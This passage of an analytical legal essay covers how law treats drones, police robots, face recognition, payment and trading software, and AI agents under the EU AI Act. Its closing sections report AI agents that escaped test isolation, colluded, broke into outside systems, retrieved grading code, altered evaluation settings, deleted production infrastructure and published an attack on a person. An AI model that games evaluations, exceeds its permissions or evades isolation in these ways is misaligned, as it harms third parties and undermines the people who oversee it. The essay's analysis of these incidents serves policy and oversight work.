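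A 249-gram drone would have to hit someone at about 25 metres a second, or 91 kilometres an hour, to deliver 80 joules. The operator of a slower drone of that weight doesn't have to register if it has no camera. Adding a tiny camera makes the drone no more dangerous to the person below, as long as the total weight stays under the limit, but the operator then has to register and put a registration number on the drone.

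A drone pilot's duty to register depends on what the sensor can do, while most GDPR duties begin when someone collects personal data. A pilot who films only empty fields must therefore still register. A phone needs no registration, even though it has a better camera. This difference makes some sense because a drone can film over a garden wall while its pilot stands out of sight, and the registration number helps the authorities trace the pilot. The exemption for toys is harder to justify this way, since a toy drone can film over the same wall.

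Since January 2026, Britain has required operators of drones with cameras to register if the drone weighs 100 grams or more. The threshold for drones without cameras is 250 grams.

### Whether watching is itself a harm

The case for regulating sensors before they act rests on two kinds of harm. The first is exposure, when someone loses control over who knows where they went, whom they met or how they look at home. The second is deterrence, when people avoid lawful activities because someone may be watching. A patient may stay away from an addiction clinic with a camera at the door, even if the clinic never looks at the recordings.

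In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the CJEU struck down a law that made telecoms companies store records of everyone's communications. It held that storing the records interfered with privacy even if they weren't sensitive and storing them inconvenienced no one. The court also thought that keeping and using the records without telling people would probably make people feel they were under constant surveillance.

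There is some evidence that people change their behaviour when they are watched. In *Long-term Effects of Ubiquitous Surveillance in the Home* (2012), Oulasvirta and colleagues put cameras and microphones in ten volunteer households in Finland and logged their computer and phone use. The residents found ways to keep some activities private, but many got used to the surveillance over six months. The study was very small and excluded anyone unwilling to live with cameras. Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics fell after the 2013 revelations about US government surveillance, but it could not completely separate fear of surveillance from other reasons for reading less about terrorism.

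The opposing view is that the law should wait until somebody uses the information. Most recordings disappear without anyone watching them, and the same recording can be used to convict an attacker or to help a stalker. Rules on use can distinguish between these cases instead of burdening both, as rules on collection do. The US Supreme Court took a related position in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), in which political activists challenged the army's collection of information about civilians. The court held, by five votes to four, that the activists could not sue merely because the programme's existence discouraged their political activity, and that they needed to show a specific harm or the threat of one.

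EU law partly accepts this argument in compensation claims. Austria's postal company had used statistics to guess which political parties people might favour, and one man was upset to learn that it had linked him to one. The company had not shared this guess with anyone. In 2023 the CJEU held that a breach of the GDPR entitles someone to compensation only if it caused damage, but that the damage does not have to reach any minimum level of seriousness. A regulator can still act against unlawful collection that caused no damage.

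Waiting for misuse works badly when the victim cannot discover it. A job applicant will rarely learn that an employer looked through old camera footage, and nobody can make a leaked recording secret again. The argument for waiting is much stronger when a sensor keeps nothing. A robot vacuum cleaner that uses its camera to avoid chair legs and deletes each image within a second puts its owner at very little risk. A clinic that keeps a searchable record of its visitors has already put them at risk, because a thief, a future owner or a curious employee could use the record long after the clinic made it.

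## What changes for the police when a camera can follow people or use force?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and American courts judge the two separately. Learning something private about a person may count as a search, even if the police never touch them. If police grab someone by the arm, they have seized that person, whether or not they learn anything. When police fit a Taser to a camera drone, search rules still apply to the camera, and seizure rules begin to apply to the Taser.

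### When watching becomes a search

Police normally need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime. A judge grants one only if there is good reason to expect that the search will find something. Police can search without one in an emergency. Looking at what any passer-by could see is usually not a search. In two 1980s cases, the Supreme Court let officers without a warrant look into a fenced back garden from a plane at 1,000 feet and into a greenhouse from a helicopter at 400 feet.

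Using a sensor can count as a search even if the sensor doesn't move or enter anything. In Kyllo v. United States (2001), federal agents suspected a man in Oregon of growing marijuana under hot lamps. They pointed a thermal imager at his house from a car across the street and saw that part of the garage was unusually warm. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that this was a search, because the device was not in general public use and revealed details of a home that the agents could otherwise have learned only by going inside. The first reason is weaker now that anyone can buy a drone with a thermal camera.

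Carpenter v. United States (2018) extended protection to movements outside the home. Police had obtained a week of records showing which phone masts a robbery suspect's phone had connected to. The Court held that people reasonably expect the whole of their movements to stay private, even though strangers can see many of them. Police used to follow people for weeks only rarely because it took so many officers, but phone records made it easy.

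A federal appeals court applied this reasoning to aerial cameras. According to EPIC's *4th Circuit Rules That Baltimore Warrantless Aerial Surveillance Program Violates Fourth Amendment* (2021), planes photographed 32 square miles of Baltimore every second, and police could track individual movements for up to 12 hours a day. In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), the Fourth Circuit held that police conducted a search when they accessed the data, because it let them infer things about people from the pattern of their movements. The vote was eight to seven, according to ABA Journal's *Spy plane surveillance violates Fourth Amendment, en banc appeals court rules*. The city had already let the programme lapse.

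The Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026). Police investigating a bank robbery had a warrant ordering Google to hand over data on every phone within 150 metres of the bank around the time of the crime. Google's records located a phone to within about 20 metres and logged a new position roughly every two minutes. Police narrowed the list in stages to three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The government argued that obtaining two hours of someone's location data reveals too little to count as a search. The Court disagreed, because even a short record can show a visit to a psychiatrist, a defence lawyer or a political rally, and because police could choose those two hours from a complete archive. It left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

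None of these cases settles whether the police need a warrant to have a drone follow one man down the street for an hour. In 1983 the Court allowed officers to tail a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin using a hidden radio beeper, and in Chatrie it distinguished that case partly because the car had stayed on public roads. The police can probably still follow the man without a warrant if the drone keeps to public streets and records only him. The argument for requiring one is much stronger if the drone watches him through a bedroom window, or if the police keep months of footage from a whole fleet and look through it later. Using a network of fixed cameras could therefore be a search even when following someone with a single drone is not.

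State legislatures have filled some of this gap. Ohio's 2026 law requires a warrant for a drone search whenever officers would need one to search in person, with several exceptions, according to Police1's *New Ohio police drone law stipulates warrant requirements, exceptions* (2026). Maine requires warrants for drone use in criminal investigations and bars police from using drones to watch people exercising their rights of speech and assembly, according to a report by the trade site DroneXL (2026) on Portland's purchase of a police drone.

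### When force becomes a seizure

In *Torres v. Madrid* (2021), officers in New Mexico shot a woman as she drove away, and she escaped. The Supreme Court held that applying physical force to a person's body "with intent to restrain" is a seizure, however slight the force and even if the person gets away. The Congressional Research Service's *Torres v. Madrid* (2021) explains that the Court relied on old arrest cases in which a mere touch was enough. Force applied by accident might not count, so a police drone falling on a bystander is probably not a seizure, although the bystander may have an ordinary injury claim.

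An officer who shouts "stop," however, seizes a person only if that person obeys, and the same is presumably true of an order given through a drone's loudspeaker.

Once police have seized someone, courts ask whether the seizure was reasonable. The leading case is Graham v. Connor (1989). Dethorne Graham, who had diabetes, felt his blood sugar falling and went into a shop for orange juice, but saw a long queue and hurried out. An officer found this suspicious and stopped the car Graham's friend was driving him in. In the encounter that followed, Graham suffered a broken foot. The Court held that judges must ask how much force a reasonable officer on the scene would have used. They consider how serious the crime was, whether the person was an immediate threat to officers or others, and whether he was resisting or fleeing. They also allow for how often officers have to decide in a split second.

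Much of this fits a remote operator poorly. Someone steering an armed robot from a control room is in no danger and may have minutes to think. A threat to the robot is only a threat to property, and courts have valued human safety above property since the spring gun cases. To justify force, the operator would need to point to a danger to other people, such as hostages or nearby officers. The operator's extra time is more relevant after Barnes v. Felix (2025), which requires courts to look at the whole encounter and not just the moment before the shot.

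The Fourth Amendment would still apply to police force used without a human operator. In Brower v. County of Inyo (1989), police had put a lorry across a road behind a bend, and a man fleeing in a stolen car hit it and died. No officer made a decision at the moment of the crash, but the Court held that the complaint from the man's family described a seizure because the police had stopped him by a means they had deliberately put in place for that purpose. An automatic drone that fires at a fleeing suspect would seem to meet the same test.

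| Police device | Is it a search? | Is it a seizure? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed camera on one public street | Usually not | No |
| Planes that record a whole city's movements | Yes, when police access the data, according to the Fourth Circuit | No |
| Drone that follows one person along public streets for an hour | Probably not, but unsettled | No |
| Drone that uses a thermal camera to look into a home | Yes, under Kyllo | No |
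| Drone that orders someone to stop | Depends on what it records | Only if the person obeys |
| Drone that hits someone with a Taser to stop them | Depends on what it records | Yes, even if the person escapes |

### From the Dallas bomb to the 2026 proposals

In July 2016 a gunman in Dallas killed five police officers and injured nine others. After hours of negotiation failed, police attached explosives to a remotely controlled bomb disposal robot, drove it close to him and detonated them. Har and Lauer's *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’* (2022), an Associated Press report, describes this as the first time American police had killed a suspect with a robot. The robot had almost no autonomy, and its makers had designed it to disarm bombs. Because officers could turn it into a weapon within hours, it is hard to regulate such machines by their intended purpose.

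San Francisco tried to write rules in advance. A new California law made police list their military-grade equipment and seek public approval for using it. In November 2022 the city's supervisors voted 8–3 to let police use robots carrying explosives when lives were at stake and there was no alternative. Protests followed, and a week later the supervisors voted unanimously for a temporary ban, according to The Robot Report.

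Most of the police drones that cities bought or approved in 2026 were for watching. *LAPD on Track to Launch Drone as First Responder Program* (2026) reports that Los Angeles police commissioners approved a donation for 24 drones in February. In May, Dallas began sending eight remotely piloted drones from fire stations to emergency calls, and DroneXL (2026) reported that one helped officers remove a man from a motorway the next day. In June, the sheriff's office in Sacramento County, California, published a video of a small drone using a dangling magnet to pull a knife from the hand of a motionless suspect. The magnet was a form of actuation, though not a weapon, and it shows how easily a sensing drone can gain a new ability.

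In June, the New Orleans police website carried a drone manual that allowed weapons with the police superintendent's written approval. 404 Media's *New Orleans Cops Published Policy Document Allowing Weaponized Drones* found that a version dated 1 July replaced this with a ban on weapons and hazardous materials. The police said the earlier manual was a draft and that they would not arm drones. Their 2024 manual had also banned weapons, so the June version would have removed an existing limit. On 24 June, the city council voted 4–3 to pay for more drones after police assured councillors that these would not carry weapons.

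Other proposals are more openly about force. The company Campus Guardian Angel planned to test drones in Georgia and Florida schools in autumn 2026. The drones can distract a gunman, crash into him or spray him with irritants. Senator Jim Justice has proposed a federal pilot programme for police drones that carry non-lethal weapons such as Tasers. In October an Atlanta councillor, Liliana Bakhtiari, introduced the Human Authority over Lethal Technology Act, according to WSB-TV's *As AI in policing grows more powerful, Atlanta leaders debate* (2026).

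### What a ban covers

By 2017, seven states, including Maine and Virginia, had barred police from using armed drones, according to a count by CBS News. In 2015, a North Dakota bill would have banned all weapons on police drones, but legislators narrowed the ban to "lethal weapons" after lobbying by a police association. The resulting law did not ban Tasers, tear gas or rubber bullets, though police still needed a warrant for most drone surveillance.

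The distinction between lethal and less-lethal weapons is less sharp than the terms suggest. In 2017 Reuters found more than 150 American deaths in which coroners had named a Taser as a cause or contributing factor. A drone could make less-lethal weapons more dangerous if it aims poorly in wind or if nobody is close enough to give first aid afterwards. But a rule that bans a drone with a Taser while still letting an officer use a gun could lead to a death that the drone might have prevented.

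Federal law restricts some of what North Dakota allows. Since 2018, flying a drone with a "dangerous weapon" has required permission from the Federal Aviation Administration. The term covers weapons readily capable of causing death or serious injury, so a manufacturer could argue that it excludes a Taser or pepper spray. Justice's bill would avoid that dispute by requiring the agency to set up a streamlined approval process. The federal rule doesn't cover robots on the ground.

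A broader bill from the Massachusetts House of Representatives, *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026), would criminalise making, selling, owning or operating a robot or drone with a weapon. Its definition of a weapon includes chemical irritants and anything else designed to injure or incapacitate. A first offence would carry at least 18 months in custody. The bill defines robotic devices to include both machines that follow an operator's commands and machines that respond to sensor data, so the ban does not depend on autonomy.

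Under the bill, police could still use armed robots to dispose of explosives, to destroy property when someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and for some training and testing. They could blow open a door to reach a hostage but could not repeat what the Dallas police did. The bill also makes it a crime to restrain someone physically with a robot, "whether or not acting under color of law", so it binds officials too. The police exceptions cover only robots with weapons or similar equipment, so police could break the law by using an unarmed robot to pin a suspect to a wall.

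The House passed the bill by 155 votes to 1 on 20 May, according to House Speaker Ron Mariano's *House Passes Judiciary, Public Health and Transportation Bills* (2026). It was still pending on 20 July, according to the law firm Mintz (2026), with the formal session due to end on 31 July. The bill's exceptions for police probably helped it pass the House. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a similar bill that had no such exceptions, according to Police Magazine's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Prohibit Police Use of Weaponized Drones* (2024).

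The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wants a stricter ban. In June 2026 it argued that a law must bar both drones and ground robots from doing any bodily harm, including with pepper spray, rubber bullets or Tasers, or by ramming. EFF also thinks cities should not buy armed machines. It thinks San Francisco's policy falls short because the policy bans only deadly force by robots.

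EFF's inclusion of ramming matters because a drone can hurt someone without carrying a weapon. Human Rights Watch's *Don’t Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) describes a 2021 New York City bill that addressed this by banning armed police robots and any robot use that was substantially likely to kill or seriously injure someone. The second ban would have covered the Dallas robot whatever it was built to do. But the bill would have allowed an unarmed robot to cause lesser injuries, which EFF's test would not.

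The ban on buying is easier to enforce than a ban on use, because a purchase leaves a public record and an armed drone the police already own is tempting to use in a crisis. The purchase ban would not have prevented the Dallas bombing, though, since the police there already had the robot and the explosives.

### The case for sending a robot

Police want robots mainly so that officers do not have to walk up to an armed person. An officer who meets a man with a knife may shoot because he fears being killed. If a robot goes in first, nobody has to shoot to protect it, and negotiators gain time. Justice argues that drones with non-lethal weapons would protect captives, bystanders and suspects as well as officers. Even an unarmed drone can prevent a risky encounter by showing that there is no emergency. In a six-month Los Angeles trial with about 3,000 drone flights, police could cancel the patrol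 in roughly 10% of responses.

These benefits come mostly from distance and information. A camera, a loudspeaker and a way to deliver a phone provide much of both. A weapon adds a benefit only when talking has failed and someone is still in danger. Such cases occur, as in Dallas, but there is little evidence on how well armed drones would perform in them. EFF points out that the school drone demonstrations it had seen used stationary mannequins, and that a gunman who shoots at a drone may hit people running away behind it.

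Distance may also make force too easy. Matthew Guariglia, an EFF analyst, told 404 Media that officers would find force less of a burden, emotionally and physically, if they could use it "by pressing a button". His prediction is plausible, but distance could instead reduce the use of force if officers shoot too soon because they are frightened. A department that allowed armed robots could test both ideas by publishing a record of every deployment, including those that ended without force. The Massachusetts bill would require police to report every quarter on each use of an armed robot.

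In *Policing Police Robots* (2016), Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, accepted that robots could make arrests safer for officers and suspects. But the law on police force developed around human officers who face danger, and she thought lawmakers should decide how far it should apply to robots before police departments settle the matter by buying them. Lawmakers would have to decide whether a robot may use force at all, and how much control a person must keep over it.

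Courts can adapt Graham to a remotely controlled robot by asking what the operator knew and how much time they had. This will be harder with a robot that selects its own target, because courts ask what a reasonable officer would have done, and the decisions that mattered may have been made by a programmer who set a threshold two years earlier and a police chief who bought the software. Joh's argument for legislation is strongest for these robots, because a ruling after someone's death comes too late to set that threshold.

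### Live face recognition in the EU

European law also restricts some kinds of police sensing more than others, even when the equipment cannot move. The AI Act bans police from using live remote biometric identification in public places, with some exceptions. Such a system typically compares the faces of everyone passing a camera with a watchlist and alerts officers immediately. Lighter rules apply when police use the same software to search recordings later.

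The exceptions to the ban cover searches for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, specific and imminent threats to life, terrorist threats, and suspects in listed serious crimes. A member state must first pass a law allowing such use. Police then need approval from a court or an independent authority for each use. In urgent cases they can start without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop and delete the data.

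A system used for later searches is high-risk but not banned. Police looking for a particular suspect or convicted person must seek approval beforehand or within 48 hours. They don't need approval when first trying to identify a suspect from evidence directly linked to the crime. They cannot run searches unconnected to an offence, or make a decision that has a harmful legal effect on someone based only on the software's output. The ban on live use has applied since February 2025.

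Besides the effect on crowds and protests, the Act's recitals give other reasons for treating live use more strictly: errors may fall more heavily on some ethnic groups, and live use has immediate effects and leaves little opportunity for checks or corrections. A detective who finds a possible match in last week's footage can check it against phone records before visiting anyone, but an officer alerted in the street has to act before the person walks away.

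In February 2024, a police camera near London Bridge wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, who worked with young people to prevent knife crime, to someone on a watchlist. Officers held him for nearly half an hour and asked for his fingerprints, although he showed them identification. The camera only sent an alert, but the wrong match still led to his detention because officers acted on it.

In both Carpenter and Chatrie, the US Supreme Court majority was especially worried that police could use stored data to reconstruct the movements of people whom nobody had suspected when it was collected. Searching a year of recordings for everyone who visited a mosque would let police do the same. Live systems deserve tighter control over what officers do in the street, but that is no reason to be lenient about large searches of an archive. The AI Act's ban on searches unconnected to an offence meets part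 of this concern, but the Act's exception for identifying a first suspect leaves police considerable freedom.

### Automated decisions by the police

Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, a 2016 EU law on personal data in criminal investigations, is the police counterpart of the GDPR's Article 22. It forbids solely automated decisions with adverse legal or other significant effects, unless EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards, including at least the right to have a person intervene. Consent or a contract cannot justify such a decision, which makes sense because suspects have little power to bargain with the police.

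Article 11 does not cover an alert that an officer checks before stopping someone. If the alert automatically locked a station gate or sent a drone to follow the person home, no officer would have made the decision, and the police would need a law that allowed it. Article 11 also applies to purely digital action, such as software that puts someone on a no-entry list. It does not cover an armed robot under an officer's control, because it applies only when no person makes the decision, regardless of how much harm the decision can do.

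### The British position

Britain allows more live face recognition than the AI Act does. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used it unlawfully on Ed Bridges, a campaigner whom its cameras had probably scanned while he was shopping and again at a protest. The court objected to how the force used the technology, not to the technology itself. The force's policies left officers too free to choose whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras, and it had not done enough to check whether the software was biased.

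Police carried on under revised policies, relying on their general common law powers and on data protection, equality and human rights law. In December 2025, there was still no statute written specifically for live face recognition, and the Home Office opened a consultation on what one should contain and who should oversee it. In January 2026, before the consultation closed, the government announced that it would increase the number of vans with live cameras from 10 to 50. A general code can respond to new technology faster than a statute, but police had bought much of the equipment before Parliament voted on when they could use it.

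### Police robots and the gap in EU law

Suppose a European company builds a ground robot specially for police raids, with a Taser and software that picks out people holding weapons. The Machinery Regulation excludes the robot because it was designed for police use. The EU's radio equipment rules do not apply to equipment used exclusively for public security, and the General Product Safety Regulation covers only consumer products.

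The AI Act excludes military systems but not police ones, and it probably fills only part of the gap. The robot is not covered by any of the product safety laws that the Act relies on, and the Act's list of high-risk police uses includes assessing evidence, predicting reoffending and profiling suspects, but not using force. An authority could argue that software profiles a person when it judges whether they are dangerous. If that argument failed, face recognition on the robot could be high-risk while the software that fires the Taser was not.

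Human rights law still applies to police who use an armed robot. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, they may use force that could kill only when it is absolutely necessary, and courts examine how they planned the operation as well as who fired. But the Convention mainly lets a court judge the police after an injury. It does not require an engineer to show before sale that the robot holds fire when its radio link drops. Governments could close much of this gap by requiring police forces to buy only robots that have passed an independent test against the Machinery Regulation's safety requirements, with extra tests for the weapon.

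## Does software that acts only on other software count as acting?

EU payment law counts a purely digital action as acting. An app that can order a payment from someone's bank account needs stricter permission than one that only reads the balance, although neither moves anything physical.

### Reading an account and paying from it

An account information service is a sensing system. It collects data from a customer's bank accounts and shows it in one place, such as a budgeting app. A payment initiation service tells the customer's bank to pay someone, often an online shop, without holding the money. *Directive (EU) 2015/2366 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015), usually called PSD2, covers both.

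A company that only reads accounts has to register with its national regulator. It submits a business plan, a security policy and details of its directors. It needs no minimum capital, but it must have insurance against claims that someone gained unauthorised access to customers' data or misused it. The EBA, the EU's banking authority, has confirmed that the company does not have to describe its controls against money laundering when it registers.

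A company that initiates payments needs full authorisation. The regulator also examines its major shareholders and its money-laundering controls, and the company must start with at least €50,000 of capital. Its insurance has to cover payments that the customer never authorised or that went wrong.

| What the company can do | Permission | Initial capital under PSD2 | Initial capital under the new rules |
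| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read account data | Registration | None | None |
| Order a payment from the customer's bank | Authorisation | €50,000 | €50,000 |
| Run payment accounts and carry out transfers | Authorisation | €125,000 | €150,000 |

The new rules are a directive and a regulation that will replace PSD2. In the final compromise text, the Council of the EU (2026) kept the €50,000 requirement because there was no evidence that it was inadequate. Most payment companies need more capital as the value of the payments they handle rises, but companies that only read accounts or initiate payments are exempt from that calculation. The exemption makes sense because they hold no customer money. A fault in a large payment initiation service could still misdirect far more money than a fault in a small one, so the EBA must consider the size of the business when it sets criteria for the minimum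 insurance.

*Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council adopted both texts on 29 October by 27 votes to 0, but that Parliament still had to vote on them. *Ue*, a report by the Italian news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, says that member states will have 21 months after publication to put the directive into national law, and that the regulation will apply in stages after 18 to 21 months. PSD2's thresholds will therefore probably apply until at least mid-2028.

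A company that initiates payments needs authorisation even if its customers approve every payment, so the threshold does not depend on autonomy. The law also treats reading payment data as potentially harmful, since a list of payments can reveal a customer's illness, religion or debts.

### Trading without a trader

MiFID II, the EU's 2014 directive on financial markets, has a threshold that depends on autonomy. It defines algorithmic trading as trading in which an algorithm automatically determines details of an order, such as whether to place it, when, at what price and in what quantity, "with limited or no human intervention". An order that a trader types in is not algorithmic trading, even if it is for the same shares at the same price as one that a computer generates.

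Software that only passes orders to an exchange or processes completed trades is outside the definition. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, has also said that an algorithm that only tells a trader about an investment opportunity does not count, as long as no algorithm then executes the trade.

A firm that uses algorithmic trading must notify its own regulator and the authority that supervises the exchange. A more detailed regulation from 2017 requires the firm to test its algorithms away from the live market and to set limits when it introduces them, for example on the number and value of orders. Automatic checks must block orders that are too large or too far from the market price. Staff must monitor trading in real time, with alerts that reach them within five seconds of a problem. In an emergency, the firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange.

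Cancelling an order does not reverse trades already made. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell shares worth $58 million but mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it, and the rest went to an algorithm that began selling the shares in pieces across Europe. By the time the trader cancelled the order, the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion. British regulators fined the bank almost £62 million in 2024. They criticised the bank for having no limit that would have rejected the whole order and for letting the trader dismiss a warning without reading all of it.

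For most firms, algorithmic trading adds duties without changing their legal category. High-frequency trading, in which a system sends large numbers of orders at very high speed, can also change the category. A firm that trades only with its own money can often avoid authorisation as an investment firm, but not if it uses high-frequency trading.

These thresholds can already apply to AI agents. A company whose agent orders transfers from customers' accounts at other banks would probably need authorisation to initiate payments. An agent that chooses the price and quantity of a share order is doing algorithmic trading, whether it uses a neural network or a simple formula. Few other areas of law have such clear thresholds for digital action, so an agent that deletes a company's files or writes to its customers may not cross any legal threshold.

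### Agents under the AI Act

According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Act's existing definitions already cover agents, so they are not a separate category. An agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and an interface that makes the whole an AI system. Different rules therefore apply to the model and the finished agent, and different companies may be responsible for each.

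Under the EU AI Act, an agent is high-risk only if it meets the ordinary tests in Article 6. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents with the same design can therefore be subject to very different duties. One that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while one that summarises meeting notes only has to meet transparency rules, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI. The Act also bans AI systems that manipulate people in harmful ways. The Commission considers this ban particularly relevant to agents, though it describes its views on agents as preliminary.

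The July 2026 amendments put the words "Agentic AI" into the Act, but only in a list of codes. Independent assessment bodies use these codes when they apply for permission to check particular types of AI system. Code AIH 0401 is for emerging technologies that no other code covers, "including Agentic AI". It affects which bodies may check an agent, but not whether the agent needs a check. The list does not define "Agentic AI".

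### Autonomy and systemic risk

A model's autonomy can matter more than the finished agent's. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. The Commission can also designate a model below that figure, using criteria in Annex XIII such as the model's size, training data and number of users. Point (e) of the annex covers tests of the model's capabilities, including its level of autonomy and the tools it can use. The Commission says these factors can be decisive.

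Most leading models probably exceed the computing threshold, so point (e) matters most for a smaller model that is unusually good at working alone. If a company trained a modest model that could carry out a long series of cyberattacks without help, the Commission could designate it even if the company sold it only as a programming assistant. This designation depends on what the model can do, unlike the high-risk rules for hiring software, which depend on the provider's intended purpose.

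The provider of a designated model must test it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how to meet these duties. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that 24 companies have signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not Meta.

Companies that follow the code must always assess four risks. Three are that the model could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or manipulate others harmfully. The fourth is loss of control, in which people can no longer oversee the model effectively. The tests must reflect how people will use the model, so if customers will build agents with it, the company must test it with tools and on long tasks as well as on single questions. The company must also define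 how much risk is acceptable, leave a safety margin, and restrict or withhold the model if the risk is too high.

The code is much less specific about how to control an agent once it is running. It suggests measures such as ways to identify agents and monitor incidents, but lets each provider decide which are appropriate. Gardhouse and colleagues note that it does not discuss emergency stops for agents. A bank must be able to cancel its trading algorithm's open orders at once, but the code places no equally precise duty on the provider of a model that could run thousands of agents.

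### Where the high-risk rules fit badly

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that several of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are better suited to software that produces one answer than to software that carries out a long task. For example, the Act requires appropriate accuracy, which is easy to measure if the software reads number plates. Accuracy is much harder to measure if an agent allocates scarce housing assistance and has to balance speed, fairness and local priorities, because there may be no single correct answer.

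They think the robustness requirement is more useful, because an agent should keep behaving well when conditions change. But the Act mainly describes robustness in terms of technical faults and backup systems. In an experiment at the *Wall Street Journal*, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude ran a vending machine. It lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A backup computer would not have helped, because staff could talk the agent into bad decisions.

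The Act also requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts them in a safe state. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this will work for agents that act very quickly or do things nobody can undo. Stopping an agent doesn't recall an email it has already sent, and a half-finished change to a database may be worse than a finished one. These are good reasons to require more than a stop button, but the button is still useful. Citigroup's trader could not reverse the sales that had gone through, but cancelling the order prevented many more.

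A third criticism is that the Act requires providers to design ways for people to oversee a high-risk system but does not clearly require deployers to put complex oversight measures into practice. Deployers often decide which files, accounts and tools an agent can reach, so they may have more influence over the possible damage than the company that sold the agent.

Nannini and colleagues propose limiting the damage an agent can do by restricting the commands available to it. An agent that summarises someone's emails needs to read the inbox but not to send or delete messages. Connecting it to the mailbox through an interface with no delete command is safer than writing "do not delete emails" in its instructions, which the model might ignore or an attacker might trick it into breaking. They argue that the Act's cybersecurity requirement already makes such limits mandatory for high-risk agents.

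Payment law similarly separates reading from acting, but it requires a separate legal permission for each. The AI Act usually puts an email agent that can only read messages in the same category as one that can also delete them.

*The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) reports that in December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment and caused a 13-hour outage in part of the company's cloud service. Amazon blamed overly broad access permissions, not the AI. Even if that is right, the agent could cause the outage only because it had permission to delete the environment.

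Narrow permissions cannot prevent every harm, because an agent can misuse the permissions it is given. In February 2026, a volunteer rejected an agent's contribution to a software project, and the agent wrote and published an article attacking him. Any agent allowed to publish text could do the same. The volunteer had not bought the agent or agreed to its terms, and he could not change its settings.

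When an agent harms an outsider, the cause may also be hard to find. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents once they establish a causal link between the system and the incident. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the cause may be a combination of the model, a tool from another company and the deployer's settings, and that each company may hold only part of the evidence.

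The two papers draw different conclusions from these problems. Nannini and colleagues think providers should start by listing everything the agent can do, the data it uses, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. They believe existing law can then guide most providers, except those whose high-risk agents change in ways that nobody can trace. Gardhouse and colleagues think policymakers need to change course soon. A list of permitted actions would help with an agent like Kiro, but it may give false reassurance if an agent can break out of its intended environment.

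### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), the independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored rather than stealing the answers.

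Five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers, changed the settings of an evaluation and retrieved private grading code, according to OpenAI's account, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #195* (November 2026). OpenAI called the break-in at Hugging Face a "warning shot".

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package in a public software repository, which could have exposed people outside the test.

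The mistake in the setup let the Claude models reach outsiders, but Anthropic did not think it fully excused their actions. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (September 2026) concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, August 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*; The Indian Express, September 2026, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*).

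None of these agents had a body, yet all of them affected organisations that had no part in the tests. The incidents also show the weakness of judging an agent by the actions its developer means to allow. These agents were meant to have no power over outsiders, but they gained it because their isolation failed.

Even if the AI Act's high-risk rules had already applied, they would not have covered the tests, because testing a model's hacking skills is not one of the listed uses. The Act also generally excludes testing before a product goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. It is unclear how this exception applies to a test that reaches the real world by accident. The rules for general-purpose models fit better because the code of practice tells providers to assess both cyberattacks and loss of control.

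### Liability for actions that nobody intended

Criminal law does not fit these cases well. The main American computer crime statute generally applies to people who intentionally access a computer without permission. OpenAI's agents were supposed to stay isolated, so it would be hard to prove that anyone at the company intended them to enter Hugging Face. In State v. Green, the owner lost a defence because no one held the necessary belief when the spring gun fired. In a computer crime case, a lack of intent would help the company, because the prosecution has to prove intent.

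California took a different route and sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026). This argument does not require anyone at OpenAI to have wanted the break-in. OpenAI could respond that nobody had seen so many agents cooperate in this way before, but that response would be much weaker in a case about a later incident, since every leading company now knows that it can happen.

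A draft federal bill, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and place government evaluators inside AI companies. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Transformer (December 2026) describes it as a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of the bill's measures would start only after 18 months. Two other proposals in Congress would also create a federal regulator for the most advanced AI, but none of the three is law.

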